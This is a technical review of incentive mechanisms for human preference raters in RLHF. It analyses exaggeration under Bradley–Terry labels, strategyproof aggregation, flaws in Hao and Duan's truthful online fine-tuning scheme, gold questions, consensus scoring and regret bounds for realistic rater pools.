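The payment gives raters a reason to report the preference they perceived, so that the split in their reports still reflects the reward gap. The payment doesn't measure any one rater's confidence.

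To test the method, Chen and colleagues computed payments for 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. Over 75 per cent would have earned a positive amount with their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone's answers were random. Nobody received these payments when making the rankings, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to them. Chen and colleagues also chose a fairly uniform group, mostly from one part of Japan, to fit the model's assumptions. They warn that the method may fail when tastes are polarised. In the example above, if both of the other raters have the opposite tastes, a rater loses 0.32 by answering honestly and gains 0.32 by lying. The payment also assumes that raters care only about money and not about which answer wins.

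### Why intensity invites exaggeration

Raters who do care which answer wins can exploit the information in Bradley–Terry choices. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study ordinary RLHF, which pools all the choices without recording who made them. They assume that a rater's preferences depend linearly on known features of the answers, and that training questions have the same distribution as users' later questions. Under these assumptions, the trained model benefits each person exactly as much as if it answered every question by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice.

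A rater who chooses A 60 per cent of the time gains by choosing it more often. If there are 100 raters with equal influence, switching to always choosing A raises the model's chance of giving A by 0.4 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under Bradley–Terry labels, a rater always does better by reporting stronger preferences in the same direction, so no finite exaggeration is optimal.

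In the limiting case where raters always choose their preferred answer, they have no room to exaggerate. RLHF then amounts to a vote on each question, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it is strategyproof, or truthful, because a vote for the less preferred answer can only make that answer more likely. Raters who are already decisive also have little incentive to exaggerate, since someone who chooses A 99 per cent of the time can add only one percentage point.

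Strategyproofness loses information about how strongly raters prefer an answer. Suppose 90 raters prefer A by a reward gap of 0.1 and ten prefer B by a gap of 2. B has the higher total benefit, 20 to 9. The table shows the model's total benefit to raters relative to a coin toss between the two answers.

| How the model answers | Chance of A | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on honest Bradley–Terry choices | 48% | 0.17 |
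| Trained on fully exaggerated choices | 90% | −4.4 |
| Always gives B | 0% | 5.5 |

Exaggerating changes the choices of the raters who care least by the largest amount. Those with a gap of 0.1 go from choosing A 52 per cent of the time to always choosing it, while those with a gap of 2 go from choosing B 88 per cent of the time to always choosing it. Honest noisy choices would slightly favour the better answer, but when everyone exaggerates, the model usually gives the worse one.

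Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when each rater has the same influence on every question, such a vote can do arbitrarily badly relative to the best possible model. The loss was limited in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and language-model answers. The worst cases occur when a strong minority opposes a weak majority, which didn't happen in these datasets.

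### How much detail to ask for

Reports with no upper limit leave the most room for manipulation. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate a separate reward function for each rater and then combine them. It shows that a single rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a huge preference about a feature nobody cares about. It also proves that, without further assumptions, with $k$ raters any strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best model.

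One proposed method takes the median of the raters' estimated preferences on each feature. Suppose five raters value brevity at −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the last rater claims 30 instead, the mean rises from 1 to 6.4, but the median stays at 1. The method is only approximately strategyproof because each estimate contains error, but the incentive to lie shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. The method also assumes that the model can vary every feature independently.

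Probabilities can't exceed 1, so they leave less room for exaggeration than unlimited rewards do, but a rater who exaggerates still has more influence than an honest one. Compared with a neutral 0.5, an honest report of 0.6 favours A by 0.1, and a false report of 1 favours A by 0.5. In a vote, both raters have equal influence.

Whether this matters depends on what the learner needs. Suppose most of 100 raters honestly report a probability of 0.6, while the rest report 0 because they want B.

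| Raters who want B | Average probability | Share of votes for A | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the learner only has to choose between A and B, votes are safer than averaged probabilities. Seventeen dishonest raters can bring the average probability below one half, but it takes 51 to win a vote. If the learner needs the probability itself, the average report is closer to 0.6 with 10 or 20 dishonest raters, and the vote share is closer with 40.

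Probabilities have a further advantage if outcomes eventually become known. When an honest belief of 0.6 is well calibrated, reporting it gives an average loss of 0.24, while reporting 0 gives 0.60, a difference of 0.36. With votes, the average loss is 0.40 for an honest vote and 0.60 for a dishonest one, a difference of 0.20. Under Hedge with the same learning rate, dishonest raters therefore lose weight relative to honest ones almost twice as fast with probabilities as with votes.

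The median does best in the table, since it stays at 0.6 until half the raters are dishonest. But it limits the effect of exaggeration by limiting the effect of all extreme reports, including honest ones. With the 90 raters who slightly prefer A and the ten who strongly prefer B, the median reward gap favours A by 0.1, which is the same result as the vote.

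## A proposed truthful mechanism for raters in online fine-tuning

Hao and Duan's scheme for online RLHF avoids the limits of yes-or-no choices by asking raters for probabilities and scoring them against facts that the platform learns later. They claim that honest reporting is optimal and that regret grows only as $\sqrt T$, even if just one rater reports per round. The regret bound holds when every rater reports, but the proof for one rater per round contains an error, and that theorem is false in general. Honest reporting is exactly optimal only if raters care about raw weight and treat rounds as unrelated.

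### The weekly cycle

In the 2026 version, Hao and Duan give more detail on their loop of reports, fine-tuning and reweighting. A round might last a week and covers a set of prompts, such as whether a route is congested between 5:20 and 5:40 pm, with two candidate answers each. The platform fine-tunes the model on the weighted average of the reports by DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It then waits for physical measurements that show which answers were correct. California's transport department, for example, has nearly 40,000 detectors in its road surfaces but releases their data to outside platforms only after a delay. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. Once the measurements arrive, the platform updates each rater's raw weight, using the average squared error $\bar\ell_{i,t}$ over the round's prompts:

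$$w_{i,t+1}=w_{i,t}\,(1-\eta\,\bar\ell_{i,t}).$$

The mechanism is ordinary multiplicative weights with squared error, which Roughgarden and Schrijvers had already shown to be truthful for experts who want a larger raw weight in the next round. Hao and Duan apply it to fine-tuning and assume that each rater wants to maximize the sum of their raw weights over all rounds.

A platform that verifies every prompt could fine-tune its model on the correct answers from past rounds. Raters are more useful if they know about current conditions that the platform cannot yet verify, or if verification is expensive. If it is expensive, the platform could check a random sample of prompts. The sample's expected average error equals the average error over all prompts, and the weight update is linear in the average error, so honest reports would still maximise a rater's expected weight in the next round.

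### When honesty maximises total raw weight

The truthfulness proof has two steps. First, squared error is proper, so an honest report maximises the rater's expected raw weight in the next round. Second, each later weight is that weight multiplied by further factors, so Hao and Duan conclude that a lie lowers all of them.

The second step needs the rater to believe that this round's outcome is unrelated to how well they will forecast later. Their proof does not state this condition, although their separate result about new raters explicitly assumes independent rounds. Without it, honesty can be far from optimal. Suppose a rater gives congestion a 50 per cent chance this week. If it occurs, the rater expects to predict every later week perfectly, and if it does not, every later week will be a coin toss. Extra weight now is worth more to the rater if congestion occurs, because later losses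 will not erode it. Write $F_1$ and $F_0$ for the sum of later weights that one unit of next-round weight is expected to produce in the two cases. The best report $p$ for a belief $b$ then satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{F_1}{F_0}.$$

With five raters, 500 rounds and Hao and Duan's learning rate, $F_1/F_0$ is about 6.7, and the best first report is 0.87 instead of 0.5. The example is extreme, but one week's traffic often carries information about the next week's. ELF and FPL-ELF depend on a similar assumption. Correlation between prompts in the same round does not cause this problem, because the update adds their losses without multiplying them.

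The objective also leaves out the weight after the last round, so raters have no incentive in that round either to lie or to be honest.

### The regret bound

For $K$ raters, Hao and Duan set

$$\eta=\frac23\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{T}}$$

and prove that regret against the raters' beliefs is at most $3\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$, or about $2.12\sqrt{T\ln K}$. This proof is correct. It is the usual argument about the total raw weight, with an unnecessary term of $\eta^2T/8$ in the upper bound on its logarithm. Without that term and with a slightly different $\eta$, the bound is the standard $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$.

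For five raters over 500 rounds, the theorem limits regret to about 60, or 0.12 per round. Over 20 rounds, the length of the main fine-tuning experiment, the limit is 0.60 per round. A learner that ignored the raters and always predicted 0.5 would lose only 0.25 per round, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an experiment that short.

Regret here measures the squared error of the averaged reports that become training labels. Hao and Duan do not prove that lower regret produces a better fine-tuned model, and DPO can discard some of the extra accuracy. For example, if the platform turns an average of 0.6 into a plain preference for the first answer, an average of 0.9 would produce the same label.

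### Faulty checks and new raters

Hao and Duan also analyse a platform whose verification is sometimes wrong. If it reverses the correct answer with probability $\varepsilon$, independently for each prompt, a rater with belief $b$ does best by reporting

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,b+\varepsilon.$$

A rater should report the probability that the check will favour the first answer. With a 10 per cent error rate, a rater who believes the first answer is better with probability 0.9 should report 0.82. The report never differs from the rater's belief by more than $\varepsilon$, and the bound on average regret rises by at most $2\varepsilon$ per round. The proof of the second result overlooks this adjustment, but including it does not change the bound.

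Independent, symmetric errors do less harm than one-sided ones. If a detector misses one traffic jam in five and never reports a false one, a rater who believes the probability of a jam is 0.9 should report 0.72. Raters learn to predict the detector's output instead of actual traffic jams, and collecting more data does not remove the bias.

An accurate rater who joins late can also overtake an established rater in expected weight. Suppose the newcomer starts with a tenth of the established rater's weight and has an average loss 0.1 lower. Under the settings for five raters and 500 rounds, the newcomer overtakes the established rater within 431 rounds. Hao and Duan describe this as quick adaptation, but it could take most of the 500 rounds.

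A newcomer is assumed to start with less weight than the established rater, but there is no rule for setting that starting weight. The original raters all start at 1, and raw weights can only fall. After 250 rounds, a good rater with an average loss of 0.09 has a raw weight of about 0.30, so a new account that started at 1 would have more than three times as much. Unless the platform gave newcomers less weight, raters could gain by abandoning their accounts and registering again.

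### Raw weight and influence

The platform weights each report by the rater's share of the total weight, so raw weight alone does not determine a rater's influence. If all five raters lose 0.25 in every round, each raw weight falls from 1 to about 0.001 over 500 rounds. By Hao and Duan's measure, every rater has lost nearly all their influence, but each still controls a fifth of the average. Hao and Duan themselves write "we care about the relative weighted aggregation" when explaining why falling weights do not matter to the platform.

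Freeman and colleagues raised this objection to Roughgarden and Schrijvers's model. They wrote before Hao and Duan's papers appeared, so applying their result on share-seeking experts to the rater mechanism is an inference, though a direct one because the update rule is the same. Hao and Duan extend their truthfulness claim to any increasing function of a rater's expected total raw weight, but this does not cover shares, which also depend on the other raters' weights.

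Raw weight would be the right objective if the platform paid each rater in proportion to it, and the 2026 paper describes the weight as "weight or payment". But in the example above, every rater's pay would then fall by 99.9 per cent. If the platform instead divided a fixed budget among its raters, it would pay them by share, so the objection would apply again.

The resulting lies are small. With one prompt per round, a rater who believes 0.5 while four equally weighted rivals report 0 does best by reporting about 0.508 at the learning rate for 500 rounds, and about 0.54 at the higher rate for 20 rounds. Averaging over many prompts reduces the distortion further, because each outcome has less effect on the rivals' weights. With 20 unrelated prompts per round over 500 rounds, the best report is about 0.5004, but it returns to 0.508 if all 20 prompts are about the same traffic jam and so share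 one answer.

A rater's best report differs from their belief by at most about $0.38\,\eta$ when $\eta$ is small (0.02 in the 500-round case), whatever the weights and the rivals' reports. The same limit applies to raters who care about their share in later rounds, if they consider the rounds unrelated and their rivals do not react to earlier outcomes. Frongillo and colleagues proved the same kind of approximate truthfulness for Hedge. Because truthfulness is only approximate, the bound on belief regret rises from about $2.1\sqrt{T\ln K}$ to about $2.8\sqrt{T\ln K}$, or from 60 to 80 in the example, but the rate does not change.

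WSU also avoids the problem for raters who look one round ahead, and its regret bound is slightly better than that of Hao and Duan's mechanism.

Neither algorithm addresses the motive that Hao and Duan describe in their first paper, which is that raters want to pull the system's average towards their own preferences. Their example is a user who rates something 0 or 10 to shift the overall rating as far as possible. They infer that such a rater wants a large weight and model only that wish, although the user in the example is using their influence immediately.

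Suppose a rater with a fifth of the weight believes 0.6 but reports 1. This moves the average on that prompt by 0.08. If the round has 20 prompts, the lie lowers the rater's expected next raw weight by only about 0.04 per cent. Averaging over many prompts therefore reduces the incentive to lie to gain weight, but it also reduces the weight a rater loses by lying to gain influence. Hao and Duan's low regret depends on assuming that raters don't want to steer the model. That motive is behind the much worse limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues proved for strategyproof methods.

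### One rater per round

Hao and Duan's second mechanism consults a single rater in each round. Every rater has a score $g_i$, which starts at 1, and a weight

$$w_i=(1-\gamma)\,g_i+\gamma.$$

The platform selects a rater with probability $\pi_i=w_i/\sum_j w_j$, uses that rater's reports as the training labels, and lowers the rater's score after verification:

$$g_{i,t+1}=g_{i,t}\left(1-\eta\,\frac{\bar\ell_{i,t}}{\pi_{i,t}}\Bigl(1-\frac{\eta}{\pi_{i,t}}\Bigr)\right).$$

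The other scores stay the same. The discount in the last bracket has the same form as Zimmert and Marinov's biased losses. The theorem sets $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/(7KT)}$ and $\gamma=2\eta K$, which keeps every selection probability above $\eta$. The selected rater's next weight then falls linearly with their loss, so the rater maximises it by reporting honestly.

The mechanism is not exactly truthful for a rater who cares about the sum of all later weights, even if rounds are unrelated. A lower weight now reduces the chance of selection later, which changes the average size of later deductions. Later weights are therefore slightly nonlinear in the next weight, which gives the rater some reason to misreport slightly. This objective is also strange in this setting because raw weight falls only when the platform selects a rater, so a rater who wants raw weight would prefer never to be selected.

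The regret theorem has a more serious problem. Hao and Duan claim a bound of $2\sqrt{7KT\ln K}$, but near the end of the proof they replace a term of $1/K$ with $2\gamma/K$ on the grounds that $\gamma$ is at most one half. This step requires $\gamma$ to be *at least* one half, and in the theorem $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

Fixing this error requires changing the mechanism. Every imperfect rater's score keeps falling, but no weight can fall below $\gamma$. Once all the scores are much smaller than $\gamma$, the weights are nearly equal, and the platform selects raters almost uniformly.

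For example, suppose one of five raters always puts 0.6 on the correct answer and loses 0.16 per round, while the other four always report 0.5 and lose 0.25. Over a million rounds, the better rater's chance of being selected changes roughly as follows.

| Round | Chance of selecting the better rater |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 107,000 | 0.56 |
| 300,000 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 |

The mechanism identifies the better rater but later loses that information. Its total regret is about 68,000, while the theorem allows at most 15,000. As the series grows longer, the scores are negligible for almost all of it, so regret grows in proportion to $T$. This counterexample comes from applying the published formulas and is not an erratum by Hao and Duan.

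A simple remedy is for the platform to convert the scores into shares before it mixes in uniform exploration, as EXP3 does. A common fall in all the scores then no longer matters, and the rest of the proof gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. Zimmert and Marinov's correction of WSU-UX already has this rate and also suits myopic raters who want a larger share.

### Simulated raters

The simulations in the 2026 paper use five artificial raters and 20 prompts per round. A random process sets the correct answers, and each rater's report differs from the correct answer by a random amount within a fixed range. The best rater is off by at most 0.1, the second best by 0.45 to 0.55, and the worst by 0.75 to 0.85. When every rater reports, the best one has over 0.9 of the weight after 500 rounds. When only one reports at a time, the best rater's chance of being selected is close to 0.8 after 2,500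 rounds.

These tests are easy because the second-best rater does only about as well as someone who always reports 0.5, and the other three do worse. If the best rater's loss were only 0.01 lower than the others', that rater would hold about a quarter of the weight after 500 rounds.

The second simulation also avoids the flaw in the one-rater mechanism, because the best rater is almost perfect, with an average loss of about 0.003. That rater's score therefore barely falls in 2,500 rounds. If the best rater lost 0.16 per round and the others 0.25, the same formulas would give the best rater only about a one in three chance of selection at the end.

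In a larger simulation with 50 raters, Hao and Duan compare their mechanism with Hedge at the same learning rate. They report that Hedge's average regret does not fall as the series gets longer, which they attribute to strategic misreporting. But under Hedge, a rater who wants more raw weight benefits only from tiny lies. With 50 raters and 500 rounds, the best report differs from the belief by at most about 0.008, and this limit shrinks as $T$ grows, so Hedge's average regret against beliefs must tend to zero. The flat curve would require much larger lies than Hedge rewards, and Hao and Duan do not explain how they generated the false reports.

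### GPT-2 and radio channels

In the fine-tuning experiment, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, classifies a radio channel as busy or idle. The data come from about 500,000 Wi-Fi transmissions that five software-controlled radios recorded over four channels. In each of 20 rounds, Hao and Duan fine-tune the model on 20,000 examples and test it on 5,000. The "raters" are radio receivers whose measurements give a probability that a channel is busy.

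Hao and Duan report that their mechanism beats all the alternatives they tested, with both full and limited feedback and for every size of GPT-2. These include Hedge, the median report, and a standard crowdsourcing method that estimates each rater's reliability from agreement with the others. Of the alternatives, the median performs best. Hao and Duan show the scores only in graphs.

The paper's measure, the win rate, is the proportion of test prompts that the fine-tuned model answers correctly and the original model answers wrongly. It ignores prompts on which fine-tuning makes a correct answer wrong, so a higher win rate does not show that the mechanism produced a more accurate model. For example, if the original model is right 60 per cent of the time, a perfect model and a model that always gives the opposite of the original answer both have a win rate of 40 per cent, although the second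 is right only 40 per cent of the time.

The 2025 conference paper used a more typical language task, summarising Reddit posts, but its raters were artificial too. Hao and Duan drew both the raters' preferences and the "correct" choices at random, so neither depended on the quality of the summaries.

Neither paper's experiments used human raters, and no participant chose a report in response to the incentives. The simulations illustrate how the weights change when some reports are more accurate than others, but they provide no evidence on whether the mechanism makes human raters more honest.

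## Which assumptions of the theorems hold for human raters

In Hao and Duan's traffic example, road sensors eventually show which answer was right, so a rater is in much the same position as a forecaster. Most RLHF raters judge things that no sensor can measure, such as which of two explanations is clearer. The argument from experts to raters has seven premises:

1. After the reports, the learner observes an outcome that the reports do not determine.
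2. Raters hold beliefs about that outcome, not only preferences of their own.
3. Raters gain from having more weight.
4. Raters know that their weight depends on their accuracy.
5. Rounds are independent of each other.
6. The same raters stay for the whole series.
7. The best single rater is a sensible standard for the learner.

If all seven assumptions hold, a truthful algorithm gets honest reports and predicts almost as well as the best rater's beliefs would have. Honest reporting requires an outcome and raters who have beliefs about it, want the algorithm to give them weight, and know something about how they are scored. If raters plan ahead, it also requires independent rounds. The regret bound requires an outcome and a fixed pool of raters. It doesn't require independent rounds, because Freeman and colleagues allow an adversary to choose the outcomes. The assumption about the best rater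 determines only whether low regret is useful.

### Checkable answers and audits

Some questions put to raters have an outcome, such as which of two programs will pass a set of tests or which of two summaries gets a date wrong, but others do not, such as which of two poems is more moving or whether a joke is too cruel. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, write that language annotation "usually has no clearly correct label". *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) likewise argues that traditional quality checks do not work for preference data, because annotators differ and individual items have no true label.

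A company can create an outcome for a question of value by writing a policy and having auditors apply it. A question such as "Does this answer break our rule on medical advice?" then has an official answer, and a proper loss can score raters' reports against it. But raters who want more weight will predict the auditor's verdict, whatever they think of the rule. Their predictions are useful if the company wants to enforce its policy, but they do not reveal what the raters value.

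Random checks are enough to keep honest reports optimal, under WSU as under multiplicative weights. Suppose the learner audits each comparison with probability $q$, decides this only after the reports are in, and updates the weights only after an audit. With $\eta$ tuned to the expected number of audits, the regret bound over all comparisons rises from $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ to

$$2\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{q}}.$$

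Auditing one comparison in ten therefore makes the bound about 3.2 times larger.

### Gold questions

Annotation platforms often mix gold questions, which are items with known answers, into ordinary work. In Labelbox's annotation software, the first five items in a labeler's queue are gold questions and each later item has a 10 per cent chance of being one, according to the documentation page *Benchmark*. A rater who has read this page can take special care with the first five items, but the later gold questions are harder to anticipate.

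Liu and colleagues analyse a contract that pays a bonus to annotators who pass a test on $n$ gold questions. When the test is reliable, annotators work just hard enough to pass, so the company has to keep the pass mark close to the level of effort it wants. The variance of the test result therefore shrinks only at the rate $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, whereas if effort were fixed, a larger test would quickly become almost perfectly reliable. Ignoring constants, going from 25 gold questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

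They conclude that gold questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary ones. To find such questions, they pick the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model agreed with the human label more than 90 per cent of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

An experiment with 90 annotators on the research platform Prolific compared realistic gold questions with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who answered every gold question correctly were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one, and the gap was larger with the realistic gold questions. Realistic questions were therefore better at identifying careful annotators, but the comparison doesn't show that they made anyone more careful or honest.

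Near-certain answers also limit what a learner can infer about raters. If every rater gets the obvious questions right, WSU leaves their weights equal, however much their accuracy differs on hard questions. The regret bound covers only the gold questions. It would extend to the rest if the gold questions were a random sample, but Liu and colleagues choose easy ones on purpose.

### When agreement replaces the outcome

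When nobody knows the right answer, platforms can score raters by how often they agree. Labelbox calculates a consensus score for any item labelled by two or more people. By default, the first set of labels entered counts as the consensus, though a reviewer can choose another. Project managers can then turn the consensus labels into gold questions for everyone else. On one lesser-known labelling platform, a worker's score rises when a label matches the consensus and falls when it doesn't, and it falls faster after a streak of disagreements, according to the platform's help page *Trust Score & Worker Levels*.

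When a learner scores raters' reports against other raters' choices, a proper loss rewards raters for predicting each other. Suppose a rater is 80 per cent sure that answer A is the accurate one, but expects 70 per cent of other raters to choose B because it reads better. Under squared error, the rater's expected loss is 0.46 for honestly reporting 0.8 and 0.21 for reporting 0.3. The loss is still proper, but it elicits the probability that another rater will choose A rather than the probability that A is accurate.

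Scoring raters against the majority's answers can, over many rounds, remove the best rater's influence. Suppose 49 of 50 raters always give the same answer, which is correct on 90 per cent of 10,000 comparisons, and the fiftieth is always correct. All 50 report certainty, and the learner uses WSU with the usual learning rate of about 0.02. If the learner calculates losses from verified answers, the fiftieth rater ends up with nearly all the weight, and the learner makes about 200 mistakes. If it uses the majority's answers instead, the fiftieth rater's share of the weight falls from 0.02 to less than one ten-billionth, and the learner makes about 1,000 mistakes, even though its regret measured against the majority's answers is almost zero.

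A rater who wants weight would anticipate this and vote with the majority from the start, so the learner would never receive the information that only this rater has. If the consensus is weighted by the raters' shares, a rater with more than half the weight decides the consensus and so can never be counted as wrong.

Scoring raters by agreement with the current reward model has a similar effect. Suppose the model gives A a 90 per cent chance of being preferred, but only because A is longer. A rater who can see that A is padded still does best by reporting 0.9. If all raters do this, the new labels confirm the error they should have corrected. Choosing gold questions by a reward model's confidence carries a milder version of this risk, since a rater who is right where the model is confidently wrong fails the test. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts check the selection.

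AI judges are already part of quality control at the data-labelling company Scale AI. Its *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents check each annotation against a project's quality rules and human experts review edge cases. Scale requires the agents to match expert human reviewers before it deploys them. Checking annotations against written rules differs from checking their agreement with a reward model, but a rater who learns what an AI judge tends to accept can still gain by tailoring annotations to it.

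Peer prediction uses agreement more carefully, by rewarding reports for being informative about other people's reports. Chen and colleagues' three-way payment for comparisons is one example. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to evaluating language models. It relies on a classical result that peer prediction encourages honesty if all participants start with the same beliefs, but it calls this assumption unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace it.

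Putting such scores into WSU would create a new incentive to lie, because a rater gains weight when rivals do badly. If the learner scores a rival against this rater's report, the rater can lower the rival's score by misreporting. The learner could prevent this by scoring competing raters only against reference raters who have no weight to gain. Even then, low regret would mean only that the learner did well on agreement scores.

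### Beliefs, tastes and unstable answers

A programmer who has seen many similar bugs may be 80 per cent sure that a piece of code will fail, which is the kind of belief the theorems assume. But someone choosing between two birthday poems has a preference, and there is no further fact to be unsure about. Their report of 0.8 might reflect a strong liking for one poem, a guess about other people's tastes or a wish to sound moderate.

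Some raters do not have a settled preference either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated ratings by the same people in two public datasets. In the first, one annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a standard chatbot greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the second, annotators rated how harmful prompts were, including three pairs with nearly the same meaning but different wording. In 29 per cent of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 15 points.

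Such errors don't necessarily cancel out. Less consistent annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points less harmful, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. They also accept that many RLHF tasks, especially those in which one answer is clearly better, probably measure stable preferences.

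Under WSU, a rater whose opinion changes from day to day still does best by reporting their current opinion. These reports are honest but noisy, which lowers the standard the learner has to match. Differences in how raters interpret the question are harder to detect than inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both annotators can be honest and consistent, but a learner that scores them against a single outcome will treat one as a bad forecaster.

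Raters' answers can also depend on how well they expect the agent to perform after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. If the short road saves 10 minutes and a crash is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, a rater should prefer the short road only if the trained car would crash less than 1 per cent of the time. In the paper's study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their stated preferences. Two raters with the same values can therefore give different answers if they expect the agent to perform differently, and the learner can't score either answer until training is over.

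Some raters report an AI's answer instead of their own. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of the thousands of contractors OpenAI uses to improve its models lost their jobs for having AI do the work. WSU would not discourage this if the chatbot were more accurate than the rater, because copying it would then raise the rater's expected share. The learner might even benefit on questions of fact, but when the question is about what people value, the learner needs the rater's own answer.

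### What raters want and what they know

Raters on commercial platforms have reasons to want something like weight. Scale AI says in *Our Commitment to Contributors* that people who consistently deliver high-quality work gain access to priority projects. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, qualify for better-paid tasks by answering screening questions falsely, such as by claiming experience they don't have. This supports the assumption that some workers will lie for access to work, but it doesn't show how many would lie about which answer is better.

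WSU is truthful for raters whose benefit rises in proportion to their share, but access often depends on a threshold. Suppose a rater believes the event in the next item has probability 0.6 and needs a squared error below 0.1 on that item to reach a higher pay level. An honest report has an error of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so it never meets the threshold. A report of 0.7 has an error of only 0.09 if the event happens, which gives the rater a 60 per cent chance of reaching the higher level. The help page with the consensus scores describes such thresholds, for example a trust score of at least 0.60 after ten tasks.

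Raters may also care little or not at all about their weight. A rater on a flat fee gains nothing from a higher share after their contract ends, and a rater who seeks influence wants weight only as a means to it. Effort matters too, because the theorems assume that forming beliefs takes none. With 50 equally weighted raters and $\eta$ tuned for 10,000 rounds, a rater who studies a question and lowers their expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16 gains about 0.000035 of expected share. If the platform divided $10,000 of work in proportion to the new shares, the extra effort would earn the rater about 35 cents on average.

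Raters must also believe that accuracy earns weight. The platform with the trust scores tells its workers what raises and lowers their scores. By contrast, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union Communications Workers of America, lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the problems US data workers face. Raters who don't know the scoring rule have to guess it, and if they think it rewards consensus, they will predict the majority even when the learner uses audited answers. If the rule is truthful, they still have to trust that honest reports serve them best.

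### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A myopic rater has no reason to lie under WSU, even if rounds are closely related. For raters who plan ahead, the exactly truthful algorithms require belief independence. This is plausible if the platform shuffles unrelated questions from a fixed list, say one on French grammar followed by one on chemistry. It is less plausible if many questions concern the same ambiguous guideline, because a rater who learns how an auditor interprets it can predict many later verdicts.

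In online RLHF, raters' reports can also affect what raters compare next, because the platform fine-tunes the model on the reports and the new model writes the next answers. An ordinary forecasting contest doesn't have this dependence, since a forecaster can't change next week's weather by misreporting today's chance of rain.

This gives raters a reason to lie even if they want nothing but weight. Suppose a rater with 2 per cent of the weight judges long answers better than short ones, with an average squared error that is 0.2 lower, while the other raters judge both equally well. The current comparison affects which kind of answer the model will write for the next 100 comparisons. Each rise of 0.01 in the average report makes long answers one percentage point more likely. If the rater overstates the case for the long answer by $\delta$, the expected loss on the current comparison rises by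 $\delta^2$, and the expected loss over the next 100 falls by

$$0.02\,\delta\times0.2\times100=0.4\,\delta.$$

If we ignore small changes in the shares, the rater does best with $\delta=0.2$. A rater with 10 per cent of the weight would do best with $\delta=1$, or the highest possible report. In practice, one comparison seldom affects a model this much, but a rater who shades every report in the same direction could have a larger effect.

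The regret bound remains valid, because it allows questions to depend on earlier reports, but it becomes less informative. Regret compares the learner with the best rater on the questions the learner asked. If the learner had followed that rater from the start, it would have trained a different model and asked different questions. If early reports favour refusing difficult requests, for example, later comparisons mostly pair one refusal with another, and every rater predicts the audited verdicts easily. Regret is then close to zero, even though another rater's advice might have led to a much more useful model.

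The correct answer to the same question can also change during training. In the car example, a rater should prefer the safe road early on and the cliff road later, once the car drives well. So the best rater in the first month may be one of the worst in the sixth. A company can avoid most of these problems by collecting all the comparisons before training, but then it is no longer doing online RLHF.

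### Bounds for a realistic pool

The table gives the worst-case regret bounds for 50 raters and 10,000 comparisons. A bound above 0.25 guarantees nothing useful, because always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25.

| Algorithm | Ratings per comparison | Regret bound per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| WSU, every answer verified | 50 | 0.040 |
| WSU, one answer in ten audited | 50 | 0.125 |
| LB-Prod | 1 | 0.66 |
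| WSU-UX with biased losses | 1 | 0.69 |
| WSU-UX | 1 | 1.36 |

WSU's bound is $2\sqrt{10{,}000\times\ln 50}\approx396$ in total, or about 0.040 per round. A well-calibrated rater who is always 70 per cent sure has an average squared error of 0.21, and one who is always 60 per cent sure has 0.24. The bound is larger than the 0.03 difference between them, so even with full verification WSU is not guaranteed to do better than the weaker rater. In easier cases, WSU will usually do much better than the bound.

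WSU-UX's bound is $2(40{,}000)^{2/3}(50\ln 50)^{1/3}\approx13{,}600$, but the learner can't lose more than 10,000, or 0.25 per comparison, so the bound guarantees nothing. It falls below 0.25 per comparison only after about 1.6 million comparisons. The bounds for the improved bandit algorithms also stay above 0.25 here. For FPL-ELF, the exactly truthful algorithm for experts who plan ahead, the largest term in the bound falls below the maximum loss only after about 50,000 rounds.

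The comparison is less one-sided if ratings are the main expense. WSU needs all 50 raters to judge every comparison, which takes 500,000 ratings. If the learner instead collects one rating on each of 500,000 comparisons, the bound for WSU-UX with biased losses falls to about 0.10, but the learner has to verify 50 times as many answers.

Real pools can be much larger. Fortune (2025) reports a union's estimate that one contractor managed about 1,800 people who rated, labelled and trained Google's AI products. WSU's bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of raters, so it would be 0.055 for a pool this size. However, the raters would have to submit 18 million ratings.

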